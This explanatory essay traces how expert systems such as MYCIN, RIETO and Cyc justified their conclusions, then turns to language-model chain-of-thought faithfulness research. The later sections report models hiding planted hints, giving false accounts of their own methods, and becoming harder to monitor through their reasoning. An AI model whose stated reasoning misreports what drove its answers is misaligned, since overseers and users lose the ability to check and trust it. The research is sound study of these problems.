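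The simpler description still left things out. To represent the fact that a defence prevents some kind of damage, the expert system linked five items: the defence, its location, the damage, the places where the defence works, and any other damage that would disable it. The description for users linked only the defence and the damage. An engineer could read that a defence prevents illegal access without learning what would stop it from working. Wallis and Shortliffe's short answers had the same kind of omission, and in both cases the remedy is to let the user ask for more.

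### What physicians asked for

The survey that supported MYCIN's builders on the importance of explanations was Teach and Shortliffe's *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981). Teach and Shortliffe sent a questionnaire to physicians who had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980, and to a random sample of Stanford faculty and local physicians who were not attending. They received answers from 146 physicians, 85 on the course and 61 of the 149 others. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* gives the total as 200, which is too high even with the 29 non-physicians who also answered.

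The physicians rated 15 possible demands on a consultation program from −2 (unimportant) to 2 (important). Explanation came first:

| The program should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its decisions about diagnosis and treatment | 1.42 |
| Be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
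| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |

The low ratings at the bottom make the top rating more important. These physicians were willing to use a program that was sometimes wrong, so they would need some way to tell when it was. An explanation could help them do that only if it exposed the weak points in the program's argument.

The questionnaire doesn't show what kind of explanation the physicians had in mind. Someone who wanted a list of rules and someone who wanted medical reasons could both have given explanation the highest rating. It also didn't test the effects of explanations. Teach and Shortliffe conclude that physicians will reject a program that gives advice dogmatically, however accurate it is, but this is a prediction from stated preferences. They also admit they can't generalise with certainty to physicians across the country, because nearly all the physicians on the course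 had academic connections and the others came from a similar group.

They advised designers that a program should justify its recommendations in "understandable and persuasive" terms. RIETO's answer about the insert would meet that standard whether or not it matched the planner's reasoning.

### What changed auditors' minds

Swartout's informal trials showed that medical staff asked for justifications, but not whether the answers influenced them. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) tested whether explanations influenced users in a laboratory study, where 20 practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system. The system offered three types of explanation: trace, strategy and justification.

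An example about a car, from Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, makes the difference clear. A program has concluded that a clogged fuel filter stopped the engine:

| Type | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Trace | The driver reported that the engine spluttered, and spluttering can mean a faulty filter. |
| Strategy | The program checked the fuel system before the other systems because the symptoms pointed there. |
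| Justification | A clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor, so the engine fails. |

Ye and Johnson found that explanations could make the system's advice more acceptable to the auditors, and that justification was the most effective type of explanation for changing their attitudes. The sample of twenty was small, but the result fits Clancey's experience with students, who needed the reasons behind MYCIN's rules more than the rules themselves.

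This is also a reason for caution, because a justification can be true and convincing even if the program never used it, as the tetracycline rule showed. The most persuasive type of explanation was therefore also the easiest to add without connecting it to the program's reasoning.

Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply in other fields where decisions are very important, depend on judgment and are hard to verify. Medicine is often such a field. Users in these fields can't easily find out later that a convincing explanation supported a wrong conclusion, so it matters more that the explanation helps them judge the conclusion at the time.

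Gregor and Benbasat (1999), in *Explanations from intelligent systems*, later reviewed research on how people use explanations. They concluded that people won't use explanations that take too much effort to get, which is consistent with how seldom MYCIN's users added a number to WHY. They recommended that programs fit explanations to the situation and provide them either automatically, if they can do so unobtrusively, or through links. They also argued that explanations with adequate justification should be more persuasive and lead to greater trust, agreement, satisfaction and acceptance. But all four could also increase when the advice is wrong.

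### Persuading users and informing them

Lacave and Diez give two reasons why expert systems need explanations. Without an explanation, users can't reject a recommendation when it is wrong, and they are reluctant to accept one even when it is right. An explanation that is only persuasive solves just the second problem. To solve both, an explanation has to help users tell good advice from bad.

A made-up example shows why acceptance is a poor measure of this. Suppose a program gives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

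| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice that users accept | 56 | 72 | 72 |
| Wrong advice that users accept | 14 | 18 | 4 |
| All advice that users accept | 70 | 90 | 76 |
| Correct decisions by users | 62 | 74 | 88 |

The persuasive explanation makes users more willing to accept any advice, right or wrong, so it produces by far the highest total acceptance. It also leads to more correct decisions than no explanation, because most of the advice is right. But the informative explanation leads to the most correct decisions, because users accept just as much of the right advice and reject most of the wrong advice. An experiment that measured only acceptance would therefore wrongly rank the persuasive explanation higher. Researchers need to include wrong advice and count how often users accept it to tell the two apart.

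Southwick thought that a good explanation should enable the user either to act on the conclusion or to refute it, because an explanation may leave users happy with a conclusion without giving them the information they would need to refute it.

By this standard, a reconstructed explanation can be better than a faithful one. MYCIN's tetracycline rule gave physicians the child's age but no reasoning they could dispute. The explanation about bilirubin reversed the direction of the program's inference, but it listed the other possible causes, any of which might lead a physician to reject the conclusion. RIETO's "Why not?" answers could also inform users, because they included the arguments for the alternative as well as for the plan.

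Fidelity and intelligibility conflict only when one account has to provide both. Moore and Paris made fidelity their first requirement, and RIETO's answer about the insert violates it if the user takes the answer for the planner's reason. RIETO could avoid this by labelling the answer: "The planner's own reason is in the trace. Separately, a textbook recommends this size for a medium chip section." The user would then know that the textbook's argument for the plan is independent of the planner's reasoning.

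Users could also test a reason if the program let them change the facts and run it again. Tong's *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System* describes a translation program that let users return to an earlier point in a translation, change some values and restart from there. A machinist with the same facility could change the cut so that it no longer had a medium chip section, then see whether the planner still chose size 15. If it did, the chip section could not have been the planner's only reason, even if the textbook's advice was good.

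## Whether the rules recorded how experts think

Rerunning a program with different facts can show whether it used a particular reason, but not whether the physicians behind its rules used that reason. MYCIN's builders did not promise that the physicians had, but their wording was inconsistent. Scott and colleagues write that a consultation program need not be a psychological model, but one paragraph earlier, at the start of the same chapter, they refer to a program that "models an expert".

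People could easily take the explanations for an expert's reasons. The explanations used phrases a consultant might well use, such as "strongly suggestive evidence", and GUIDON taught students the rules as knowledge they should acquire.

*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* states that MYCIN's strategy for ordering questions differs from a physician's. Physicians usually form some hypotheses and choose questions that would confirm them, while MYCIN worked through its rules in numerical order. It is harder to judge whether individual rules recorded how physicians think, because a physician might well make the same connections, such as thinking of pneumococcus on hearing that a patient with meningitis is an alcoholic.

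### The link from evidence to diagnosis

In the same work, Clancey argues that the core of a typical rule did match something in a physician's mind. He concedes that the context and screening clauses did not follow the path of an expert's reasoning. But he calls the remaining connection between evidence and hypothesis "a psychologically valid association". His argument is roughly this:

1. Without its context and screening clauses, a typical rule links one piece of evidence to one or more diagnoses.
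2. An experienced physician who notices that evidence thinks of those diagnoses directly, without working through the causes in between.
3. Therefore, the rule and the physician make the same jump.

The second premise needs defending. Clancey had found that physicians often couldn't justify rules they followed. This supports the premise, because physicians who had just reasoned through the intermediate steps should have been able to list them. He also thought that meningitis encouraged physicians to skip these steps, since they have to consider many possible organisms instead of following a single chain of causes. The expert who summarised the protein table for him used the words "I think of viral infections", which describe what comes to mind rather than how viruses affect protein.

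The argument doesn't require physicians to do MYCIN's arithmetic. A physician could think of pneumococcus without having RULE535's .3, or any other number, in mind. The argument also leaves open how the physician comes to think of pneumococcus. The rule would fit equally well whether the physician had memorised a list of risk factors or remembered an alcoholic patient from last winter.

Clancey's conclusion is a reasonable interpretation of what physicians told him, but he didn't test it. He describes no experiment that compared the rules with recordings of physicians making diagnoses.

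### Could an expert diagnose without thinking about causes?

*Deep versus compiled knowledge approaches to diagnostic problem-solving* (Chandrasekaran and Mittal, 1999; first published in 1982) argues that competent diagnosis doesn't always require reasoning about causes. If it did, Clancey's second premise would be false. The paper's example is MDX, a medical program from Ohio State University that arranged diseases in a hierarchy and gave each disease its own rules. It would first establish that a patient had a liver disease, for instance, and then look for the specific disease. A rule might count a high level of a certain enzyme as evidence of cholestasis (reduced bile flow) without representing how the liver makes or releases bile.

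Chandrasekaran summarises the argument in *Towards a Taxonomy Of Problem Solving Types*. If a program has a causal model of the body and methods for using it to diagnose diseases, its developers could work out in advance everything in the model that matters for diagnosis and store it as direct links from findings to diseases. If this compiled program failed on a case, they could trace the failure to something missing from the causal model or from the methods for using it, so the original program would have failed too. For diagnosis, the compiled program can therefore do everything the original can, and do it faster.

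The compiled program can't do other kinds of task. A mechanic's diagnostic rules might lead from a hot engine to a leaking radiator, but the mechanic couldn't use them to predict what happens if the radiator leaks while the engine is running. To predict that, the mechanic needs to know that a leak reduces fluid flow and that low flow makes a running engine hot.

The weak point is the assumption that somebody has compiled everything relevant. Chandrasekaran accepts that human experts' compiled knowledge is generally incomplete, and says this is why they often fall back on causal reasoning. He suspects that experts build direct links for most of the situations they can foresee and save causal reasoning for the harder ones. In a later paper, Chandrasekaran (1987) similarly holds that problem solvers need causal models when some of their other knowledge is missing. The Bay Area meningitis cases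 fit this description.

A rule that omits causes could therefore be a full record of how a physician handles a routine case. But the argument is about what a program could do, so it doesn't establish that physicians work this way. Chandrasekaran's evidence about people is mostly an observation about medical training. New graduates know a lot of medicine, but they learn to organise it for diagnosis only gradually, through experience. This supports rules as a form of knowledge, but not MYCIN's separate inference engine. Chandrasekaran thought that experts' knowledge already contains the method for using it.

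### Do experts know what influences them?

Physicians who couldn't justify a rule may also have been wrong about which evidence had influenced their diagnoses, which would be more damaging.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgments using general theories about what would plausibly cause such judgments. They supported this by showing that observers, who could only guess at the causes, gave much the same explanations as the people who had made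 the judgments.

For MYCIN, the argument would be:

1. People often report plausible causes of their judgments instead of the real ones.
2. A physician who states a diagnostic rule is reporting what leads them to a diagnosis.
3. Therefore, the rule may contain what physicians think should influence a diagnosis, not what does.

Suppose a physician suspects *Pseudomonas* in a burned patient and gives the burns as the reason. The physician may actually suspect it because a colleague lost a patient to it the week before. A rule based on the stated reason would mention only the burns, and so would every explanation drawn from that rule.

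Other psychologists disputed the first premise. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) concludes that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that their own results could reflect demand characteristics, cues that lead people to respond as they think the researcher expects. It also objects to the comparison with observers. If a driver blames a headache on the sun and an observer guesses the same, their agreement doesn't show whether both relied on a common theory about headaches or the driver noticed the real cause and the observer guessed correctly.

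Physicians learn theories about what should influence a diagnosis, then practise applying them for years. Their theories should therefore match their habits better than a shopper's theory about stockings matches the shopper's choice. This makes the rules more credible, but it doesn't rule out influences that nobody teaches, such as a recent death.

The second premise is also open to doubt. A physician who helped to write a rule may have meant it as medical advice rather than a description of their own thinking. The rule about burns came with a five-year study of burn patients, which supports the rule whether or not Victor Yu reasoned that way when treating patients.

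### Do experts follow rules at all?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, made a more radical objection in their 1986 book *Mind over Machine*. They described five stages of skill, from novice to expert. Novices follow explicit rules they can apply without understanding the whole situation. Experts recognise a situation as similar to others they have met and usually see at once what to do. According to the Dreyfuses, an expert who has to supply rules for a program falls back on the kind that beginners use, so the program would contain a beginner's procedure.

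Part of their evidence came from chess. They had a strong player, Julio Kaplan, add up spoken numbers, at about one per second, while he played a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move. Kaplan more than held his own. This suggests that good moves don't depend on conscious, step-by-step analysis, at least in fast games. But players could still be following rules they aren't aware of, and a physician consulting on a meningitis case has far more than five seconds to think.

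MYCIN's results in the blinded evaluation suggest that such rules can reach an expert's level. But good prescriptions don't show that the Stanford specialists used MYCIN's rules, since different methods can lead to the same drug.

Clancey and the Dreyfuses both describe experts as going straight from what they see to a conclusion. A rule can describe such a habit even if the expert never consults a rule. They still differ over how much of the situation the habit depends on. The Dreyfuses thought that experts respond to the whole situation, whereas a MYCIN rule isolates a few facts and gives them a fixed weight. Clancey's umbrella example gives the Dreyfuses some support, because the meaning of each fact in it depended on the others. Adding more clauses to the rule could fix that case, but someone would have to notice each such problem first.

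### When to trust an expert's report

*Verbal Reports as Data*, a 1980 paper by the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, argues that people can report reliably on information they are already attending to, because it is in their short-term memory. Their reports become unreliable when they have to infer something about a process they never attended to. The shoppers had paid no attention to the position of the stockings, so their failure to report its influence doesn't discredit reports of thoughts that people did notice.

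In a later article, *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, Ericsson and Simon (1998) contrast thinking aloud with describing or explaining one's thinking. People who think aloud just voice each thought as it comes, but explaining requires them to look for connections and reasons, which can bring in thoughts that weren't part of solving the problem.

Applied to a physician, these distinctions suggest something like the following:

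| What the physician does | What the report draws on | Value as evidence of the physician's thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks aloud during a diagnosis | Current thoughts | Good for thoughts the physician notices |
| Recalls the diagnosis afterwards | Memory of those thoughts | Fair, with gaps |
| States a general rule | Memories of many patients, training and inference | Uncertain |
| Explains why the rule is correct | Medical knowledge that the diagnosis may not have used | Poor |

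Some experimental evidence supports the difference between the first two rows. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people who spoke while making a decision reported more, and revealed more of the steps between the initial information and the choice, while people who spoke afterwards said more about the choice itself.

MYCIN's rules belong mostly in the third row. A physician may well be aware of both noticing a patient's alcoholism and thinking of pneumococcus, so a rule linking the two could be a fairly good report of the physician's thinking. The certainty factor is much weaker evidence of that thinking, because the expert had to estimate how much one fact would change a belief across patients in general, a number that would not have come to mind with any single patient.

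These doubts don't affect the medical value of the fourth row. A physician may correctly explain that steroids weaken the immune response without ever having thought about the immune response while making a diagnosis.

Better recordings of experts wouldn't fully settle how they think either. In his 1993 notes, Clancey describes using NEOMYCIN's diagnostic procedure to interpret an expert's or a student's questions, much as one uses a grammar to analyse a sentence. The same series of questions could fit several interpretations, depending on what one assumed the person knew about the diseases. For example, a physician who asks about surgery and then about brain surgery may have asked the general question first to save questions, or may just be taking a routine history.

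### "Our representations" of what the doctors knew

As a student on the project, Clancey labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". By 1993, he thought a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know". Under the second label, the knowledge belongs to particular doctors instead of the program, and the rules are a description of it. The word "our" indicates that the people who built the program helped to create that description.

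Clancey had come to reject the idea that building an expert system meant transferring knowledge out of experts' heads. He writes that this idea treated knowledge engineers like priests who received the word from above, added nothing, and passed it down to ordinary people. The project's computer scientists had helped formulate new concepts and causal models, which Clancey regards as taking part in medical science. Between 1975 and 1977, the team put great effort into generating and testing ways to represent several cultures taken from the same part of the body at different times. They could have copied this structure down if the physicians had already had it in their heads.

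This changed Clancey's view of what a justification was for. He now called it a "design rationale", which should record what was wrong with an earlier version of the model, given how people had used it. For a rule about burns, such a note might read: "The previous rules missed *Pseudomonas* in two burned patients, so we added this one." The note would help whoever revised the rule next, but it wouldn't prove that the rule is true or that any physician reasons that way. Clancey thought people could find any number of arguments for or against a rule as circumstances changed.

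His own recollections show why such a record is useful. He gives the age limit in the tetracycline rule as eight in 1983 but as seven in 1993. He may have misremembered it, or the rule may have changed, and we can't tell which from the text of the rule alone.

Physicians supplied and revised the rules, so it goes too far to read the reassessment as saying that the builders invented them. Clancey still thought that his earlier division into strategy, structure and support held up, and in his notes he didn't withdraw the claim about psychologically valid associations. But a rule can describe a real association in terms that somebody chose, with clauses and numbers that the physician never thought of.

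He did change his idea of what students should learn. Besides the diseases in NEOMYCIN's taxonomy, he wanted them to learn where the taxonomy came from, who disagreed with it and when it would mislead them. He also wrote that, with hindsight, he would have started by challenging medical students to defeat MYCIN by picking new cases from the clinic and explaining why the program failed. Students would then have tested the rules as a model instead of absorbing them as an expert's knowledge, as they were meant to with GUIDON.

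His shift was part of a wider dispute. Clancey (1993), in *Guidon-Manage Revisited*, recalls that until the late 1980s almost all researchers working on tutoring programs agreed about the nature of human knowledge. Theories of situated cognition, which hold that thinking depends on the activity and setting, then ended that agreement.

In a talk to a panel on explainable AI, Clancey (2019) still described the programs of the expert-system era as using "computer-interpretable models of processes". He recalled that the team had used MYCIN's explanations every day to refine its models of disease and diagnosis. He thought the attempt to replicate human intelligence had produced valuable modelling methods, whether or not it had reproduced an expert.

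Clancey's recent work is more about the people who receive explanations than about the experts who supply the rules. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review he co-wrote, examines what makes an explanation good and restates his case for keeping the model of the subject, the strategy and the justification separate. Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* lists a 2021 article with Robert Hoffman on the lessons of intelligent tutoring systems for explainable AI, and articles from 2023 on making explanations more valuable to users and on testing how well people and AI systems work together.

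### Accurate about the program, wrong about the expert

An explanation can report exactly what MYCIN did and still give a false picture of how a physician thinks. The alcoholism rule contains examples of both agreement and disagreement:

| Statement | True of MYCIN? | True of an experienced physician? |
|---|---|---|
| Alcoholism counted as a reason to suspect pneumococcus | Yes | Probably |
| The patient's age had to be over 17 before alcoholism could count | Yes | Probably not as a separate step |
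| Alcoholism contributed .3 to the certainty of pneumococcus | Yes, if the premise was certain | Very doubtful |
| Alcoholics may inhale secretions that carry bacteria to the lungs | No, MYCIN had no such step | Perhaps, when asked to justify the suspicion |

The second and third statements would help somebody repair MYCIN, but a student who took them as a record of expert thought would learn habits that experts probably don't have. The last statement could teach the student some medicine, though it may not describe how MYCIN reasons or what the physician thinks during a routine diagnosis.

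Reconstructed explanations like REX's could not fix this just by sounding more like a physician, because an expert's own account may also be a reconstruction. A better way to learn how physicians diagnose meningitis would be to record them thinking aloud, then change one fact in a case at a time and see whether the diagnosis changed. For a physician deciding whether to take MYCIN's advice, the rule's medical soundness mattered much more than whether Yu had ever thought that way.

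## Explanations read from a record and explanations a language model writes

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers now run similar experiments on them, changing one thing in a question and checking whether the written reasoning mentions it. Researchers could see which rules MYCIN had applied without such a test, because it kept a record of them. Programs that reason with explicit rules are still easier to check than language models, but many no longer take their explanations from a record of the run.

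### Why the manager sold the donkey

Answer set programming is a way to solve problems, such as planning, by writing if-then rules. A program called a solver then looks for answer sets, which are sets of conclusions that fit all the rules. Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur (2026), in *An XAI View on Explainable ASP*, use an example based on the Grimms' tale of the Bremen Town Musicians. In plain English, its rules are:

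1. The manager sells an old donkey unless it is a musician.
2. A donkey is a musician unless the manager sells it.
3. A donkey over 10 is old.

The donkey is 25, so it is old. The rules then allow two answer sets, one in which the manager sells the donkey and one in which it is a musician. Suppose the solver returns the sale and the user asks why. Three existing tools all reply that the animal is a donkey and is old, but they treat the exception for musicians differently:

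| Tool | What it adds about musicians |
|---|---|
| xclingo | Nothing |
| xASP2 | It assumes that the donkey is not a musician |
| s(CASP) | There is no evidence that the donkey is a musician, because the program assumes the sale |

If the donkey isn't a musician, the rules lead to the sale, so the proof is correct. But the rules support the other outcome equally well, so a proof of the sale can't explain why the solver returned that answer set and not the other. The s(CASP) answer shows this with a circular explanation, in which the manager sells the donkey because it isn't a musician, and it isn't a musician because the manager sells it. When a solver returns only one of several answer sets, the choice depends on how the solver searches, and these proofs don't include the search.

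A proof can still be enough for a user who only wants to check the result. Multiplying 7 by 13 proves that 91 is not prime, whether the person who found those factors tried 2, 3 and 5 first or just guessed. But an engineer who wants to know why a solver took an hour needs an account of the search.

Now suppose the manager adds a rule that no donkey over 21 can be a musician. The sale is then the only possible outcome, and the rules now contain a reason for it instead of the other outcome. Eiter and colleagues describe a method that finds such reasons by changing as few rules as possible until the other outcome appears. Here, removing the new rule is enough.

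Eiter and colleagues point out that most of these tools reconstruct the reasoning after the solver has finished. s(CASP) is an exception. It works back through the rules from the conclusion the user asks about, much as MYCIN did, so its justification is a by-product of the search. Reconstruction is safer here than in RIETO, which could cite a textbook recommendation that had played no part in the plan. The solver's answer had to satisfy every rule that appears in the proof, even if the solver didn't apply them in that order.

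*XAI-LAW* (2026) describes a tool for modelling legal decisions that uses xclingo and xASP, the family of tools that includes xASP2. In one example, the tool prints a tree of sentences explaining why Carlo is guilty of injuring Beatrice. The sentences come from notes that a programmer attached to the rules. They are easier to read than raw logic, but like any canned text, they can go out of date.

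### What counts as a step in Cyc

Cyc is a far larger rule-based system. Over four decades, Doug Lenat and his team wrote tens of millions of pieces of common-sense knowledge by hand, such as the fact that people love their children. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) say that Cyc produces "a complete, auditable, step-by-step trace" of each argument, including the source of every fact and rule. Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, claims in its brochure *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) that machine learning can never explain its reasoning step by step "but Cyc always can".

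These claims are plausible, but it isn't obvious what counts as a step. Cyc once had a general theorem prover, which could in principle reason from any of its rules. It was so slow that more than a million queries in a row timed out, and the team switched it off about a decade before Lenat and Marcus wrote their paper. Cyc relies instead on over 1,100 special-purpose reasoners, each with its own shortcut.

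One of these reasoners can answer whether Austin is in the Milky Way. It works out and stores all such conclusions in advance, so it can look up the answer in one step instead of going from Austin to Texas, from Texas to the United States, and so on, possibly through dozens of links. "Cyc looked it up" would therefore be a faithful explanation of what happened when the user asked, but not a very informative one. The chain of places would be a better proof, but Cyc didn't go through it to answer this question. As with XPLAIN, the reasoning happened earlier. A "complete" trace could mean either the lookup or the chain.

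When Cyc gets the right answer too slowly, the team shows its chain of reasoning to experts who can do the task quickly and asks how they avoid the cumbersome steps. This often leads to a new reasoner that takes a shortcut. The shortcut is much like the compiled knowledge in MYCIN's rules, except that Cyc may still have the longer reasoning to use when it needs a justification.

Cyc's English explanations also leave things out on purpose. Its arguments can run to 1,000 steps, and Cycorp says the program selects the few that matter to the user and offers more detail on request. None of this makes the explanations unfaithful, but the evidence for their accuracy comes from the people who built and sold the system. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc as closed and proprietary, which makes their claims hard for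 anyone else to check.

### Letting a language model do the wording

Few people enjoy reading proofs, and language models write fluent English, so a solver could find the proof and a language model could put it into words. Eiter and colleagues mention preliminary work in which a language model interprets the user's question, the solver finds a smallest set of rules that can't all hold together, and the language model explains the conflict. *A Proof-of-Concept for Explainable Disease Diagnosis Using Large Language Models* (2025) combines language models with answer set programming in MYCIN's field.

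The proof is as reliable as before, but the language model's prose translation of it might not be. Eiter and colleagues give no error rates for such translations, which could go wrong in at least two ways in the donkey example. "The manager sold the donkey because it was 25, which counts as old" is incomplete, because it drops the assumption that the donkey wasn't a musician. "The manager sold the donkey because it was too old to work" is unfaithful, because none of the rules mention work. A language model could easily write the second sentence, since the donkey in the Grimms' story is too old to work. MYCIN's templates were clumsy, but they couldn't add a reason that wasn't in the rule.

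Omissions should be easier to catch than additions. A second program could list the facts, rules and assumptions in the proof and check that the prose covers each of them. To catch additions, it would have to decide whether every phrase in the prose follows from something in the proof.

One can also reverse the roles of the two kinds of program, so that the language model translates a problem into symbols and a solver works out the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026), a paper on testing written reasoning, notes that translating the reasoning into symbols avoids the faithfulness problem for structured tasks but isn't feasible for open-ended ones. Even for a structured task, the language model could mistranslate the problem, and the solver would then faithfully explain its answer to a different problem.

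### Planting a hint

A language model that works alone has no list of rules to print. It produces text one piece at a time, each based on the text so far. Its written reasoning, called a chain of thought, can therefore affect the answer that follows. But the calculations that choose each piece happen inside the network, and the text need not describe them.

Researchers can't compare such reasoning with a rule trace, so they test it by planting a cause they know about:

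1. They give the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say A.
2. They repeat the question with an addition, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to C, where the hint probably made the difference.
4. They check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied this kind of test to models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025). *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) puts the figure for reasoning models at less than 20%, perhaps because the rates differed between kinds of hint.

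Such numbers depend on the test as much as on the model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% on one test, but in a study by Chua and Evans, which Barez and colleagues also cite, it mentioned hints 59% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, which had no special training in reasoning, mentioned them 7% of the time in that study. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) likewise finds that the result depends on where and how the cue appears.

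The test can also misjudge individual cases. A model will sometimes guess C without using the hint, in which case it is correct to leave the hint out of its reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, dealt with this by replacing the multiple-choice questions with hard mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers that a model is very unlikely to guess.

Planted hints are artificial, so other researchers have looked for unfaithful reasoning without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses pairs of questions that can't both be answered yes. A model might say yes both when asked whether X is larger than Y and when asked whether Y is larger than X, giving a plausible argument each time. Something neither argument mentions, such as a tendency to answer yes, may have produced both answers. Models trained to reason did better on these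 questions but were not entirely faithful.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) changes ordinary prompts to find out what a model's behaviour depends on. In one example of misleading reasoning, a model chooses the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* and attributes the choice to the show being "a big hit". The method also finds reasoning that contains nothing false but leaves out too much for a reader to predict what the model would do.

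### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, and they want people to stop treating it as an explanation unless something else confirms it. Part of their case depends on defining reasoning as faithful only if it is sound, the conclusion depends on it, and it discloses all the relevant causes. Under that definition, an explanation that omits a decisive hint is unfaithful. The definitions applied to MYCIN so far separate faithfulness from completeness, so the omission alone would make the explanation incomplete but not unfaithful.

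Their other examples don't depend on the definition:

- *A silent correction.* A model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, when it should be 13. A few lines later it uses 13, without mentioning the mistake, and gets the right perimeter.
- *A step that did nothing.* A model explains that the square root of 144 is 12 because 144 = 12 × 12. When researchers delete that step, it still answers 12.
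- *A false account of a method.* Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly by recalling roughly what numbers near 36 and near 60 add up to. When someone asks how it got the answer, it describes adding the digits and carrying the one.

The last example is the most serious because the description is detailed and familiar but wrong. The researchers could tell it was wrong only because they had traced the calculation inside the network.

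Barez and colleagues think the cause may be how these models are built. A network does many things in parallel, and a single line of text can follow at most one of them. If so, better training might reduce the problem without removing it. They admit that much of the evidence comes from small models.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint test wrongly classifies incomplete explanations as unfaithful. They ran it on three small models and got the usual result, with at least 80% of the explanations failing. They then ran other tests on the failed explanations. One replaced the reasoning with three dots to see whether the answer changed, and another made the model unlearn a single step of the reasoning. For some models, at least half the failed explanations that the unlearning test could examine contained a step that affected the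 answer.

This is good evidence that a model's written reasoning can affect its answer even when it doesn't mention the hint. The hint may change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. But finding one step that affects the answer is a weak test of whether the whole explanation is faithful, because a model might write one real step and invent four others.

Zaman and Srivastava also drew many answers to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of them would mention the hint. If a model produces n answers that follow the hint, and c of them mention it, the chance of finding at least one mention among k answers is:

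1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. For the hint about the professor, one model's chance rose to almost 90% with 16 answers, while the other two stayed below 50%. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the explanations had been incomplete and that the models needed more room to explain.

The increase is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that mentions the hint at random in only 13% of its answers would mention it at least once in 16 tries about 89% of the time, because 1 − .87¹⁶ ≈ .89. Drawing more answers doesn't give any single explanation more space to mention the hint, and a user normally reads just one. It also didn't help much when the hint was in the question's metadata or consisted of black squares marking an answer. Zaman and Srivastava accept that these failures look like genuine unfaithfulness.

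METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) offers a different reply by treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad. If a task is too hard for a model to do without writing, the important steps should appear in what it writes. METR tested this with clues that ranged from giving the answer outright to requiring the model, for example, to count the characters in a Latin phrase and add 4,002. In 21,272 runs where the model couldn't use the clue without writing, METR found only three in which it plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. Dhoot, in *Where does hint following and concealment arise*, reports a similar pattern across eleven models.

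METR's standard is looser than the one in the hint test. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7. METR counts this as faithful in a "relaxed" sense because the explanation includes all the arithmetic. That makes sense for someone monitoring a model for dangerous plans, but someone who wants to know where the numbers came from would get a false answer.

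METR also had another model read the reasoning from each run and judge whether it relied on a clue. The second model flagged 99.3% of the runs that did and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. These rates are high, but if only 1 run in 100 used a clue, about four out of five flagged runs would be false positives.

The scratchpad argument may not hold for long, because it depends on models needing to write to do some tasks. The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that models that predict text better can also solve more problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can make models better at controlling what their reasoning shows. The study treats both abilities as imperfect measures, but concludes that more intelligent models will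 be harder to monitor through their reasoning. In September 2026, Constantin reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers were already seeing less visible reasoning from OpenAI's Astra.

### Would the teeth have mattered?

When MYCIN applied its tetracycline rule, it could report only the child's age as the reason. A language model would probably add that tetracycline discolours growing teeth. That fact might have led to the model's advice. But the model might instead have learned a link between young children and warnings about tetracycline, much like MYCIN's rule, and mentioned teeth because medical explanations of the warning usually do.

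One way to test whether the model's advice depended on the reason it gave would be to tell it about an invented form of tetracycline that doesn't bind to bones or teeth. If it still advised against the drug for a four-year-old and still gave teeth as the reason, its advice probably didn't depend on them. If it changed its advice, the advice probably did depend on them, at least in that conversation. MYCIN's advice would have stayed the same, but its explanation had never mentioned teeth.

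Barez and colleagues discuss a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then justifies it from the textbook. A physician can check the textbook argument, and may find it more useful than an account of the copying. Some people would say it doesn't matter that the justification leaves out the copying, as long as the medicine is right. RIETO's designers gave the same defence, and it has the same weakness here, because the next patient may not resemble any of the cases the model copied from.

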